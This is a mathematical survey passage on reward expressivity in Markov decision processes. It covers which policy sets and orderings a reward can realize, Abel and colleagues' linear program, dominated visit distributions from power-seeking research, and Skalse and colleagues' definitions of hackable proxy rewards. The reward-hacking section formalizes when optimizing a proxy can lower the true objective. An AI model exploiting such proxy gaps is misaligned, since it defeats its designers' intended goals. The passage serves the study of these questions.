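| "go to 0" | r₀ − r₁ | r₀ − r₁ | r₀ > r₁ |
| "go to 1" | r₁ − r₀ | r₁ − r₀ | r₁ > r₀ |
| "stay" | 2(r₀ − r₁) | 2(r₁ − r₀) | never |
| "switch" | ⅔(r₁ − r₀) | ⅔(r₀ − r₁) | never |

For "stay" and "switch", the two entries always have opposite signs unless both are zero. For "stay" to be uniquely optimal, for example, the agent would have to prefer state 0 when in state 0 and state 1 when in state 1. The weak inequality therefore holds only when r₀ = r₁, and the strict one has no solution. Someone who watches an agent follow "stay" and assumes that its reward depends only on the state can explain the behavior only with a constant reward. Ng and Russell's method of choosing the reward with the largest gap doesn't help here, because a constant reward makes the gap zero.

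The test is practical because its inequalities are linear in the rewards. With n states and k actions, there are n(k − 1) of them. Any positive multiple of a solution is also a solution, so we can replace "greater than 0" with "at least 1" without excluding any policy that passes. A linear programming solver can then either find a reward function that satisfies the inequalities or establish that none exists.

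The inequality also shows a second way a policy can fail to be uniquely optimal, which doesn't appear in the running example. If two actions in some state lead to the same next states with the same probabilities, the corresponding entry is zero for every reward function. For example, if a robot can cross a room either silently or while humming, and its state doesn't record the sound, no state-only reward can make any of its policies uniquely optimal.

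### Dominated behavior

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) studies which actions are optimal under most state-only reward functions. It has to exclude behavior that is not strictly optimal under any of these functions. The paper fixes a starting state s and describes a policy π by its visit distribution f(γ), the list of expected discounted visits to each state starting from s. Policies with the same visit distribution count as one, so the humming robot is not a problem.

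A visit distribution f is non-dominated if there are a state-only reward r and a discount factor γ strictly between 0 and 1 such that

f(γ) · r > f′(γ) · r for every other visit distribution f′ that is possible from s.

If there is no such pair, f is dominated.

Their example, like the running example, has two states that the agent can move between freely or stay in. Alternating between them is never uniquely optimal, because if one state gives more reward, it is better to go there and stay, and if both give the same reward, alternating ties with everything else.

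We can check this in the running example. Starting in state 0 with γ = 0.5, an agent that stays there has the visit distribution (2, 0), and one that moves to state 1 for good has (1, 1). An agent that alternates has (4/3, 2/3), which is one third of (2, 0) plus two thirds of (1, 1). Its value is therefore always a weighted average of the other two values, so it can't exceed both.

But alternating is not dominated in every environment. Turner and colleagues include another pair of states in which the agent can stay in only one, here called home, and must go back to it one step after leaving. If home has reward 0 and the other state has reward 1, an agent that starts at home gets a discounted return of 0 by staying and 2/3 by alternating, again with γ = 0.5. Alternating is uniquely optimal here because the agent can't stay in the state with the higher reward.

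Whether a policy is dominated also depends on the starting state. In the running example, "stay" is non-dominated from state 0, because there it does the same thing as "go to 0" and is strictly optimal whenever state 0 has the higher reward. From state 1, it is strictly optimal whenever state 1 has the higher reward. It is dominated only when we average over both starting states, since no reward function can give each state a higher reward than the other.

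Turner and colleagues call a visit distribution non-dominated if it is uniquely optimal for some reward function. An earlier definition by Regan and Boutilier requires only that it be optimal for some reward function in a given set. Under that definition, nothing is dominated if the set contains a constant reward, because a constant reward makes every distribution optimal. The stricter definition does exclude some distributions, but every state-only reward function still has at least one non-dominated optimal distribution, so an agent that never considered the dominated ones could still earn as much as possible.

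### Other discount factors

Making the agent more or less patient cannot make a policy like "switch" strictly optimal, even though the definition of non-dominated requires strict optimality at only one discount factor. Turner and colleagues prove in their appendix that if a visit distribution is strictly optimal for some state-only reward at one discount factor strictly between 0 and 1, then at every other such discount factor there is also a state-only reward for which it is strictly optimal. The proof covers averages over any start distribution, so it applies to the running example, where neither "stay" nor "switch" can be made strictly optimal at any of these discount factors.

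The proof constructs the new reward. Let V(s) be the optimal value from state s under the original reward and discount factor. For a new discount factor γ′, define

R′(s) = V(s) − γ′ · (the highest expected V of the next state that any action can achieve).

With this reward, the optimal values at γ′ are still V, because adding back the discounted value of the best next state gives V(s) again. In each state, the optimal actions are still those that lead to the highest expected V, so the two problems have the same optimal policies.

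In the running example, let the reward be 1 in state 0 and 0 in state 1, so that "go to 0" is uniquely optimal. With γ = 0.5, the optimal values are 2 from state 0 and 1 from state 1. For γ′ = 0.9, the formula gives R′(0) = 2 − 0.9 · 2 = 0.2 and R′(1) = 1 − 0.9 · 2 = −0.8. An agent that starts in state 0 gets 0.2 at every step, for a discounted total of 0.2/0.1 = 2. An agent that starts in state 1 gets a discounted total of −0.8 + 0.9 · 2 = 1, so the optimal values are unchanged.

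The reward function usually has to change along with the discount factor. If we raise the discount factor but keep the reward function fixed, a large later reward may come to outweigh a small earlier one, changing the optimal policy. The theorem guarantees only that a suitable reward function exists for each discount factor.

It also excludes γ = 0, where only the first reward counts. A state-only reward then depends only on the starting state, which the agent can't influence, so all policies tie. The indicator reward still works at γ = 0 if every state can be the starting state, because it depends on the agent's first action.

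## Which sets of policies can be exactly the optimal ones

The indicator reward makes one deterministic policy uniquely optimal by rewarding the action that policy takes in each state. If several actions in the same state earn the same reward, several policies become optimal. A Markov reward function can strictly realize only the sets that arise in this way, and some very simple tasks correspond to other sets.

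### A menu of actions in each state

Skalse and Abate prove that a set of policies is exactly the set of optimal policies for some Markov reward function if and only if it can be built by choosing a non-empty set of allowed actions for each state and including every policy that takes only allowed actions. This includes stochastic policies, which may mix a state's allowed actions in any proportions.

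Suppose first that every policy reaches every state. Given the menus, we can reuse the earlier reward for stochastic policies, which is 0 for every action on a state's menu and −1 for every other action. Only policies that always choose from the menus avoid every penalty, so they are exactly the optimal ones.

Now suppose we start with a reward function and want to find the menus. Let V\*(s) be the highest value that any policy can get from state s, and let Q\*(s, a) be the value of taking action a in s and acting optimally from then on. The loss of the action is L(s, a) = V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a), which is never negative and is zero for at least one action in each state. Put the actions with zero loss on the menu. Every policy π then satisfies

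(highest possible value) − V(π) = Σ L(s, a) · F(s, a), summed over all pairs.

This follows from writing the loss as V\*(s), minus γ times the expected V\* of the next state, minus R(s, a). In the discounted sum over all steps, every V\* after the first cancels, as the potentials did in potential shaping. This leaves the expected V\* of the start state, which is the highest possible value, minus the value of π. So a policy is optimal exactly when it never takes an action with a positive loss. Skalse and Abate derive the same menus more quickly from the fact that all optimal policies share the same Q\*.

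In the running example, each state has three possible menus: action 0 only, action 1 only, or either action. That makes 3 × 3 = 9 combinations, which give the nine strictly realizable sets counted earlier.

| | Action 0 in state 1 | Action 1 in state 1 | Either action in state 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Action 0 in state 0** | "go to 0" | "stay" | "go to 0", "stay" |
| **Action 1 in state 0** | "switch" | "go to 1" | "go to 1", "switch" |
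| **Either action in state 0** | "go to 0", "switch" | "go to 1", "stay" | all four |

The number of deterministic policies in each set is the product of the menu sizes, which here can be 1, 2 or 4 but not 3. To test for strict realizability, we can therefore count the different actions that the acceptable policies take in each state and multiply these counts. The set is strictly realizable if and only if the product equals the number of acceptable policies.

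Very few sets pass this test in larger environments. With n states and k actions, there are (2ᵏ − 1)ⁿ combinations of menus. For four states and three actions, that gives 2,401 combinations, while the 81 deterministic policies form about 2.4 × 10²⁴ non-empty sets.

### States that some policies never reach

When we compare values from the start distribution, the optimal policies are those that choose actions from the menu in every state they reach. An off-menu action in a state the policy never reaches can't lower its value. The loss formula still proves this, because the visit count of an unreached state is zero. *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design* (Banihashem, Singla and colleagues, 2022) defines admissible policies the same way. The designer lists admissible actions for each state, and a policy has to follow the list only in states it visits.

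Suppose the agent in the running example always starts in state 0, and the menus contain both actions in state 0 but only action 0 in state 1. "Go to 0" and "switch" are optimal because they use only actions on the menus. "Stay" is also optimal because it never reaches state 1, where its action is off the menu. Only "go to 1" does worse, so exactly three of the four policies are optimal, which was impossible when the agent could start in either state. But "go to 0" and "stay" behave identically from state 0, so the three policies produce only two distinct behaviors.

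The nine combinations of menus give only seven different sets in this environment. If the menu in state 0 contains only action 0, an optimal agent never leaves that state, so all three menus for state 1 give the same set.

### Tasks that link one state to another

Each state has its own set of optimal actions, so whether an action is optimal in one state can't depend on what the policy does in another. Abel and colleagues use this to prove that some acceptable sets are not realizable. Their example is the task of taking a different action in each of two states. They call it XOR-like, after the logical operation that is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true.

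In the running example, "stay" and "switch" are the two policies that do this. Together they use both actions in both states, so each state's menu must contain both actions. "Go to 0" and "go to 1" then also use only actions on the menus, so all four policies are optimal.

The argument extends to any two deterministic policies that differ in at least two states. If both are optimal, so is a third. When both policies reach every state, a policy that copies the first in one state where they differ and the second everywhere else is also optimal. When one of them never reaches some state, changing its action there gives another optimal policy that differs from both. This explains why Abel and colleagues find that Alice can't make the XOR task realizable by choosing the transition probabilities or the discount factor along with the reward.

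In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) restate the negative result informally, saying that every finite environment has an inexpressible acceptable set. This is slightly too strong. With a single state, every non-empty set of actions is a menu, so every acceptable set is realizable. Two states with two actions each are enough to make the statement true.

Another example from Abel and colleagues is the task "always move in the same direction" on a grid. It has four acceptable policies: always left, always right, always up and always down. If the agent may start in any cell, these policies can all be optimal only if all four directions are optimal in every cell. Every policy is then optimal, which on a three-by-three grid means 262,144 deterministic policies instead of four.

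The failure is less serious if the agent always starts in the same cell and its moves always succeed. The paths of the four policies then share only the starting cell. The designer can make all four directions optimal there, only "left" optimal in the cells to the left, only "up" optimal in the cells above, and so on. Every optimal deterministic policy then moves the agent in a single direction from the start. The original set is still not strictly realizable, but only because the optimal policies also include ones that differ from these four just in cells the agent never visits.

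A fixed start doesn't help with the task of going all the way around a grid in either direction. In a three-by-three grid with the middle cell blocked, the other eight cells form a ring. The clockwise and counterclockwise policies both visit all eight, so each cell's menu must contain both directions. This makes at least 2⁸ = 256 deterministic policies optimal. In 254 of them, the agent eventually reaches a cell where it turns back, and from then on it moves back and forth between two neighboring cells.

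Abel and colleagues explain in a summary of their work that whether a clockwise move is right depends on whether the agent was already moving clockwise. If the state recorded the agent's last move, each state's menu could contain only the action that continues in the same direction. Alice can't change the states, but she can choose one direction and reward only that.

### Faces of the polytope

Geometrically, the menus, or strictly realizable sets, are the faces of the polytope of visit counts. A reward function is a linear function on this polytope, and the points where a linear function is highest form a face. A face may be a corner, an edge, a higher-dimensional side, or the whole polytope if the function is constant. Conversely, every face is the set of points where some linear function is highest.

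The polytope is defined by the flow equations and the requirement that no visit count be negative, so setting some of the visit counts to zero gives a face. This means never taking certain actions in certain states, as a menu requires. *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs* (2021) proves that every such restriction gives a face and that every face arises this way. The correspondence is one-to-one if every policy visits every state.

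In the running example, the kite's four corners, its four edges and the kite itself again make nine faces. A menu with one action in each state gives a corner, and a menu with a choice of actions in just one state gives an edge. For instance, the edge between "go to 0" and "stay" is where F(0,1) = 0, so the agent never leaves state 0. The two missing pairs, "go to 0" with "go to 1" and "stay" with "switch", are the ends of the diagonals, which are not faces.

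When the agent always starts in state 0, "go to 0" and "stay" share a corner, so the kite becomes a triangle. Its three corners, three edges and interior are the seven sets found above.

### Separating good policies from bad ones

Range realization doesn't require the good policies to tie, so their visit counts don't have to form a face. It is enough for a flat boundary to separate these visit counts from those of the bad policies. In the plane of the kite, this boundary is a line.

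The convex hull of a set of points is the set of all their weighted averages. Miura shows that some reward function and pass mark c separate the good policies from the bad ones if and only if the convex hulls of their visit counts share no point. If the hulls did share a point, its value would have to be at least c, as an average of good policies, and also below c, as an average of bad ones, which is impossible. Conversely, Miura uses a standard theorem that a flat boundary can separate any two such hulls that don't meet. The reward function is the direction perpendicular to that boundary.

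For the kite we can go through the 15 non-empty sets by size:

- A single corner is never an average of the other three, so all four sets of one policy are range-realizable.
- The same is true of the four sets of three policies, because there the one bad policy is a corner outside the hull of the good ones.
- If two good policies are the ends of an edge, the bad ones are the ends of the opposite edge. The two edges don't meet, so these four pairs are range-realizable.
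- If two good policies are the ends of a diagonal, the bad ones are the ends of the other diagonal. The diagonals cross at (0.75, 0.25, 0.25, 0.75), so these two pairs are not.
- The set of all four leaves no bad policies to separate.

This gives 4 + 4 + 4 + 1 = 13.

A reward can range-realize Alice's earlier set, every policy except "go to 1", because many lines separate that policy's corner of the kite from the other three. No reward can strictly realize the set, because no line passes through all three of the other corners.

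For sets of two policies, however, range realization is never easier than strict realization. Suppose a reward range-realizes a pair of policies. If both are optimal, the reward already strictly realizes the pair. Otherwise, call a non-optimal one h and the other g. Some change to h's action in a single state gives a better policy. That policy must be acceptable, so it is g, and the two differ only in that state. Neither policy can have a twin outside the pair, because the twin would be a bad policy with the same value. The menus that contain both actions in that state, and the shared action in every other state, therefore strictly realize the pair. It follows that the XOR task and the two ways around the grid fail under both definitions.

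### Several rewards with pass marks

One way to avoid these failures is to use several reward functions. Miura sets a threshold for each and counts a policy as acceptable if it meets all of them. The agent then has to satisfy a set of constraints rather than maximize one total.

In the XOR task from the running example, the total visit count of action 1 is 0 for "go to 0", 1 for "stay" and "switch", and 2 for "go to 1". Let the first reward be 1 for taking action 1, with a pass mark of 0.5, and let the second be −1 for taking action 1, with a pass mark of −1.5. "Go to 0" fails the first test, "go to 1" fails the second, and "stay" and "switch" pass both. Miura solves the same task in a similar way with a discount factor of 0.9.

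This works for every set of deterministic policies in which no good policy has a bad twin. Each bad policy is a corner of the polytope, so it lies outside the convex hull of the good ones. A flat boundary can therefore separate it from them, which gives one reward function and one pass mark. The task needs at most as many rewards as there are bad policies, and often fewer, because one boundary may exclude several.

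If the lists include stochastic policies, the condition is that no bad policy's visit counts lie in the convex hull of the good policies' visit counts. No number of pass marks can accept "stay" and "switch" but reject the policy that tosses a fair coin in each state, because its visit counts are halfway between theirs. However, pass marks can single out some stochastic policies. In rock-paper-scissors, requiring each action to get at least a third of the total visit count leaves only the even mix, which no Markov reward function makes uniquely optimal.

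### Finding the reward with a linear program

When a single reward function does exist, Abel and colleagues can find it with a linear program, which maximizes a linear quantity subject to linear equations and inequalities. The definition of strict realization almost has this form already, because values are linear in the rewards. But linear programs can't handle strict inequalities, and the number of bad policies grows exponentially with the number of states.

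For the first difficulty, Abel and colleagues add an unknown ε, called the slack, which measures how far the good policies are ahead. For the second, they compare the good policies only with the fringe, which consists of the bad policies that differ from some good policy in exactly one state. The algorithm has four steps:

1. List the fringe, and compute the visit counts of every good policy and every fringe policy.
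2. For each good policy, add an equation that gives it the same value as the first good policy.
3. For each fringe policy, add an inequality that keeps its value at least ε below that of the good policies.
4. Find the rewards that make ε as large as possible. If ε is positive, return them, and otherwise report that no reward function realizes the set.

The rewards need a fixed range, because otherwise multiplying them all by a large number would make any positive ε as large as we like. A constant reward always satisfies the constraints, but only with ε = 0, so the last step rejects it. (How large ε can get is a separate question, taken up later.)

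If "go to 0" is the only good policy in the running example, the fringe consists of "stay" and "switch". The program does not check "go to 1", which differs from "go to 0" in both states. But the four values satisfy 2 · V("go to 0") + 2 · V("go to 1") = 3 · V("stay") + V("switch"), so if the values of "stay" and "switch" are both at least ε below that of "go to 0", the value of "go to 1" is at least 2ε below it.

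For the XOR task, the program requires "stay" and "switch" to have the same value, v. The equation then makes v the average of the values of "go to 0" and "go to 1". Those values can't both be below their average, so ε can't be positive and the program correctly finds no reward function.

The general proof relies on the fact that any non-optimal deterministic policy can be made optimal by changing its action in one state at a time, with the value rising at each change. A sequence of improvements that starts from a good policy can't leave the good set, because it would have to enter the fringe, where every policy is worse. So some good policy is optimal. If the improvements to a non-optimal bad policy lead into the good set, the last policy before they enter it is on the fringe, so the bad policy is no better than a fringe policy and worse than every good one.

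The menus rule out the remaining case, in which a bad policy ties with the best good one and so cannot be improved. If we change the good policy into the bad one, one state at a time, every policy along the way is optimal, though if some states are unreached, the changes must be made in a suitable order. The first of these policies outside the good set would be on the fringe, which contradicts the requirement that fringe policies be worse.

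For range realization, we drop the equations and require every good policy to beat every fringe policy. Alice can also use one program for several environments with the same states and actions by combining their constraints. Abel and colleagues show that a set may be realizable in each of two environments separately but not in both with the same reward function. Their proof uses state-only rewards, but they suspect that similar cases exist for rewards on state-action pairs. For strict realization, a case with state-action rewards would need a policy that misses a state. If every policy reaches every state, the reward of 0 on the menu and −1 off it realizes the same set in all the environments, because it doesn't depend on the transition probabilities.

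Abel and colleagues also trained an agent with a reward function that their program had produced. The environment was a small grid with a goal and a fire, where 35% of moves slipped sideways. The two acceptable policies were extremely cautious. Next to the fire, the agent moves in a safe direction until a slip carries it forward. With this reward function, Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, quickly found one of the two policies. With the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, the policy it learned remained slightly different from both, on average over 50 runs.

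### How hard the problem is

A policy has |S|(|A| − 1) neighbors that differ from it in one state, so the fringe contains at most that many policies for each good one. Since linear programs can be solved in polynomial time, Abel and colleagues conclude that finding a realizing reward function, or showing that none exists, takes polynomial time. (Their bound on the fringe omits the number of states, but this doesn't affect the conclusion.) The time is polynomial in the length of Alice's list of acceptable policies, which may be exponential in the number of states.

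The result also requires that the rewards can be any numbers. Abel and colleagues consider a version of the problem in which Alice gives a list of inequalities between policies and the reward depends on the next state. They show that this version is NP-hard if the rewards can only be 0 or 1, which means that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP.

The proof encodes a logic puzzle as a reward problem. Each variable has two final states, one for "true" and one for "false". For each variable, one policy reaches these two states with equal probability. Alice requires its value to be strictly between those of a policy that earns 0 and a policy that earns 1, so exactly one of the two states must have reward 1. For a clause such as "x or y or z", another policy reaches the three "true" states with equal probability. Its value must be higher than that of the policy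 that earns 0, so at least one of the three variables is true. A reward function that satisfies all the inequalities therefore gives a solution to the puzzle.

This hardness result doesn't apply to strict realization of a set with rewards on state-action pairs, where two reward values are always enough. We can give a reward of 1 for actions on the menu and 0 for the rest.

Describing the acceptable policies by their menus avoids the long list, but it then becomes hard to find the smallest change to an existing reward function that makes every nearly optimal deterministic policy admissible. Not all admissible policies have to be optimal, so the designer can choose which ones to favor, and there may be exponentially many of them. Banihashem and colleagues prove that even finding a change within a factor of roughly √(|S||A|) of the smallest is NP-hard. The problem becomes tractable if the agent's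 actions don't affect the transitions.

### Random sets

Abel and colleagues used their linear program to test the random sets mentioned earlier, 200 for each setting. The default environments had four states, three actions, a discount factor of 0.95 and randomly chosen transition probabilities. The team varied one property at a time: the number of states, the number of actions, the discount factor, the randomness of the transitions, the number of policies in the set, or how much those policies differ from each other, which they call spread.

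In nearly every setting, some of the sets were not realizable. The realizable fraction fell as the sets got larger. It also fell as the spread increased, which the paper describes as the most striking trend. The paper reports this decline without distinguishing strict from range realizability, and it cautions that the trends may be specific to the environments chosen.

To control the spread, they picked one policy at random and made the others by tossing a weighted coin in each state and, on heads, replacing the action with a randomly chosen one. The spread matters so much because, given the menus, two policies form a realizable pair only if they differ in exactly one state. Suppose they differ in each of the four states with probability p, independently. The chance that they differ in at most one state is 95% for p = 0.1 but only 31% for p = 0.5. If we draw two different policies uniformly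 from all 81, the chance that they differ in exactly one state is 10%, because each policy has 8 neighbors among the other 80.

When every policy reaches every state, strict and range realizability coincide for pairs of policies, so these percentages are the same for both criteria. Abel and colleagues give two as the default set size but also describe drawing the size at random. The gap they found between the two criteria can only have come from sets of three or more policies.

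## Which orderings of policies a reward can reproduce

If a task is a single deterministic policy, rewards on state-action pairs can express almost any task. Skalse and Abate also object to this definition of a task on practical grounds. In a complex environment, such as a typical robotics problem, a learning algorithm seldom finds the optimal policy, so it matters how the reward function ranks the suboptimal policies that the algorithm might find instead. They therefore define a task as an ordering of all policies, and a reward function expresses the task if it ranks every pair of policies as the ordering does.

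*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) compares 17 ways of specifying an objective and uses orderings for the same reason. Its orderings are complete, so for any two stochastic policies, either one is better or the two tie.

Few designers have preferences that detailed. With four states and three actions, there are 81 deterministic policies and 3,240 pairs to compare. With ten states and four actions, there are about 550 billion pairs. Even when Alice has no opinion about two policies, a complete ordering requires her to rank them or declare a tie, and a tie also constrains the reward function. The partial orderings of Abel and colleagues are easier to specify, because Alice can name some great policies, some good ones and some to avoid, and leave the rest uncompared.

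The argument about suboptimal learners supports correctly ranking the policies a learner might produce, which doesn't quite require a complete ordering either. Two policies that no learner would produce can be in the wrong order without doing harm, but designers rarely know in advance which policies those are.

### The zero reward again

Suppose Alice lists her policies from best to worst and asks only that each have at least as high a value as the next. The zero reward satisfies any such list, because it gives every policy the same value. Abel and colleagues notice this when they adapt their linear program to orderings, and they require a gap in value of at least ε between policies that Alice does not want to tie. Any positive ε will do, because rewards are unbounded and we can scale them up until the gaps are large enough. With this requirement, a constant reward expresses only the ordering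 in which all policies tie.

### Twelve of twenty-four

The four deterministic policies in the running example have 4! = 24 strict orderings (orderings without ties). Skalse and colleagues found by computer that reward functions can realize exactly 12 of them.

To see why, recall that adding a constant or a multiple of the shaping reward changes no comparison between policies. These two adjustments are enough to make the reward for staying put zero in both states. Two numbers remain: a, the reward for leaving state 0, and b, the reward for leaving state 1. The values become

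V("stay") = 0, V("go to 1") = a/2, V("go to 0") = b/2, V("switch") = a + b.

Each reward function is now a point (a, b) in a plane. How it orders the policies depends only on the point's direction from the origin, since multiplying both numbers by the same positive factor preserves the ordering. Any two policies tie along a line through the origin. For example, "go to 0" and "go to 1" tie where a = b, and "stay" and "switch" tie where a + b = 0. The six pairs of policies give six different lines, which cut the plane into 12 sectors. The ordering is the same throughout a sector, and any two sectors lie on opposite sides of at least one line, so their orderings differ.

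Crossing a line swaps the two policies that tie on it. Starting from a > b > 0 and turning counterclockwise, the orderings are:

| Ordering, best policy first | Next swap |
|---|---|
| "switch", "go to 1", "go to 0", "stay" | "go to 1" and "go to 0" |
| "switch", "go to 0", "go to 1", "stay" | "go to 1" and "stay" |
| "switch", "go to 0", "stay", "go to 1" | "switch" and "go to 0" |
| "go to 0", "switch", "stay", "go to 1" | "switch" and "stay" |
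| "go to 0", "stay", "switch", "go to 1" | "switch" and "go to 1" |
| "go to 0", "stay", "go to 1", "switch" | "go to 0" and "stay" |

After the sixth swap, every pair has changed places once, which gives the top row in reverse. The remaining half turn reverses the other rows in the same way.

If Alice wants the ordering in the top row, she can set a = 4 and b = 2, which gives values of 6, 2, 1 and 0. But she can't have "go to 0" first, "go to 1" second, "stay" third and "switch" last. The equation that links the four values makes the average of "go to 0" and "go to 1" equal to three quarters of "stay" plus one quarter of "switch". So "go to 0" and "go to 1" can't both rank above the other two policies or both rank below them, which rules out eight orderings.

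The other four unrealizable orderings alternate between the two kinds of policy, as in "stay", "go to 0", "switch", "go to 1", from best to worst. Here "go to 0" is worse than "stay" and "go to 1" is worse than "switch", so the average of "go to 0" and "go to 1" is below the plain average of "stay" and "switch". But the equation puts extra weight on "stay", which is better than "switch", so it requires the first average to be above the second.

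The six lines meet only at the origin, so three policies can tie only if all four do. If we allow ties, there are 75 ways to rank four policies, and reward functions can realize 25 of them: one for each of the 12 sectors, one for each of the 12 half-lines between them, and one for the origin.

The number of realizable strict orderings depends on the environment and the kind of reward. Any γ strictly between 0 and 1 gives 12. At γ = 0, the kite becomes a square, whose opposite sides are parallel, so the six tie lines reduce to four and only eight strict orderings are realizable. With state-only rewards, "stay" and "switch" always tie, so none of the 24 strict orderings is realizable.

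In larger environments, the realizable share of strict orderings is tiny. With four states and three actions, the plane becomes an eight-dimensional space, which 3,240 tie surfaces can cut into at most about 1.5 × 10²¹ regions, while the 81 deterministic policies have about 5.8 × 10¹²⁰ strict orderings.

### When two rewards disagree

Skalse and colleagues study orderings to find out when it is safe to optimize a proxy, a reward function that stands in for the true one. They call two reward functions hackable on a set of policies if the set contains two policies such that one function gives a strictly higher value to the first and the other function gives a strictly higher value to the second. Otherwise, the functions are unhackable.

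*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls this definition "particularly strict", since two reward functions are hackable if they rank even one pair of policies in opposite orders. But it doesn't count as a disagreement if one reward function ranks two policies equally and the other doesn't. A trivial reward is therefore unhackable with respect to every reward function, much as it weakly realizes every set of policies. Skalse and colleagues explicitly exclude trivial rewards and pairs of equivalent rewards, which order the policies identically, and ask whether any other unhackable pairs exist.

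If a proxy is unhackable, a change of policy that raises its value never lowers the true value. But because unhackability allows ties, a change that leaves the proxy's value the same can still lower the true value. With a trivial proxy, which gives every policy the same value, the agent may end up with the worst policy.

Two reward functions can each be unhackable with respect to a third but hackable with respect to each other. Suppose a reward in the running example gives 4 for leaving state 0 and nothing otherwise, so that "go to 0" and "stay" tie for lowest. Adding 1 for leaving state 1 ranks "go to 0" above "stay", while subtracting 1 ranks it below. On the four deterministic policies, both modified rewards are unhackable with respect to the original, but they are hackable with respect to each other because they rank these two policies in opposite orders.

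### All stochastic policies

Skalse and colleagues prove that, on the set of all stochastic policies, two non-trivial reward functions are unhackable only if they are equivalent. Under a non-trivial reward, the policies that tie with a given policy lie on a flat surface in the space of visit counts. In the kite, this surface is a line. If two rewards have different surfaces through some interior point, some policies near that point are better than the policy at that point under one reward and worse under the other. Unhackable rewards must therefore have the same surfaces and increase in the same direction across them.

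For example, a reward of 4 for leaving state 0 and a version that also gives 1 for leaving state 1 are unhackable on the four deterministic policies. But they rank the following two stochastic policies in opposite orders. The first policy tosses a fair coin in each state to decide whether to leave, and the second leaves state 0 about 57% of the time and state 1 about 36% of the time. Under the original reward, the first policy gets 2 and the second gets 2.04. With the extra reward, the first gets 2.5 and the second gets 2.44.

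The problem remains even if we consider only nearly optimal policies, or only nearly deterministic ones. The proof requires just a small region of policies in which every action probability can vary freely, and both sets contain such a region.

Skalse and Abate use this theorem to show that a single Markov reward can't express a simple rule for breaking ties. Suppose Alice ranks policies by one reward function and breaks ties with another. A single reward function that reproduced this ordering would never reverse a strict preference given by her main reward, so it would have to be equivalent to the main reward. It would then leave the same ties unbroken. The only exceptions are when the tie-breaking reward breaks no ties, because it is trivial, or equivalent or opposite to the main one. For a finite set of policies, Alice can add a small enough multiple of the tie-breaking reward to the main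 one, as with the extra reward for leaving state 1 above.

### Finite sets of policies

Skalse and colleagues find that, on a finite set of policies, every reward function has an unhackable partner that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. They prove this by gradually changing a non-trivial reward into its negative without passing through a trivial one. This eventually reverses every strict preference, and each must become a tie before it reverses. At the first new tie, no preference has reversed, but the reward is no longer equivalent to the original.

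*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), which extends hackability to errors in an agent's model of its environment, points out that the theorem also requires that the visit counts not all lie on one line. Along a line, a reward can only increase in one direction, increase in the other, or stay constant, so the path from a reward to its negative must pass through a trivial one. The visit counts of two policies always lie on one line, so when *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* applies the definition to a pair of policies, two non-trivial rewards are either equivalent or opposite on that pair.

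### Turning preferences into ties

An unhackable proxy may both create and break ties. Skalse and colleagues call a proxy a simplification of the true reward if it turns at least one strict preference into a tie, keeps every existing tie, and reverses no strict preference.

They illustrate this with a robot that chooses which of three rooms to clean. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives a reward of 1 for each room is a simplification. If the kitchen is worth 3, the same proxy is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom above cleaning only the kitchen. If each room is truly worth 1, a proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and bedroom but not the kitchen is unhackable, but it isn't a simplification because it breaks the tie between cleaning only the attic and cleaning only the kitchen.

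In the running example, each of the 12 realizable strict orderings has exactly two non-trivial simplifications, one on each edge of its sector. For the ordering "switch", "go to 1", "stay", "go to 0", we can tie the top two policies or the bottom two, but we can't tie the middle two without tying all four. An ordering with one tie has only the trivial simplification, since the rewards that keep the tie lie on one line through the origin.

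Let D be the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the visit counts of all the policies in the set, and let T be the number of independent directions in which tied policies differ from each other. A non-trivial simplification exists exactly when T ≤ D − 2. If we ignore adjustments that change no comparison, the rewards that keep the existing ties form a space of dimension D − T. If this dimension is 1, we can only rescale the reward, reverse it or make it trivial. If it is 2 or more, we can gradually change the reward into its negative without passing through a trivial one, and stopping at the first new tie gives a non-trivial simplification.

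Skalse and colleagues state this test with the number of linearly independent visit-count vectors in place of D. That number is D + 1, because the flat space does not pass through the origin. Taken literally, their version implies that the orderings with one tie in the running example have a non-trivial simplification, but they have none. They also conclude from it that any reward function without ties on a finite set of two or more policies has a non-trivial simplification. This is false for two policies, because the only possible tie is the trivial one.

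## Why almost every reward function has one optimal policy

If a reward function's values are random, ties like those in the last section almost never occur. In a finite environment, two policies with different visit counts tie only for a set of reward functions that has no volume in the space of all reward functions, just as a line has no area in a plane.

### Ties take up no volume

With n states and k actions, a reward function on state-action pairs is a point in a space of nk dimensions. Two deterministic policies with visit counts F and F′ tie exactly when

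(F − F′) · R = 0.

If F and F′ differ, this is a linear equation in R with at least one nonzero coefficient, so its solutions form a hyperplane, a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the space around it. A hyperplane has zero volume in that space (measure zero).

There are kⁿ deterministic policies, so there are at most kⁿ(kⁿ − 1)/2 of these hyperplanes, and a finite union of sets of measure zero has measure zero. A reward function outside all the hyperplanes gives different values to any two deterministic policies with different visit counts, so exactly one list of visit counts has the highest value. A stochastic policy with different visit counts can't match that value, because its value is an average of the deterministic policies' values.

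In the running example, the six pairs of policies give six hyperplanes in a four-dimensional space. They appeared earlier as the six lines that cut a plane into 12 sectors. With four states and three actions there are up to 3,240 hyperplanes, which together still have no volume. "Almost every reward function" here means that if we draw the rewards from a normal distribution, or any other distribution with a density, the probability of a tie is zero.

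### What exactly is unique

The proof above doesn't show whether almost every state-only reward has one optimal policy. In the running example, state-only rewards form a two-dimensional plane in the four-dimensional space of rewards, and this plane has zero volume. Every state-only reward could therefore be an exception, and in one respect they all are, because "stay" and "switch" always tie under a state-only reward.

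In the doctoral thesis *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) proves a separate lemma for this case. For any fixed starting state and discount factor strictly between 0 and 1, the state-only reward functions with more than one optimal visit distribution have measure zero under any continuous distribution of rewards.

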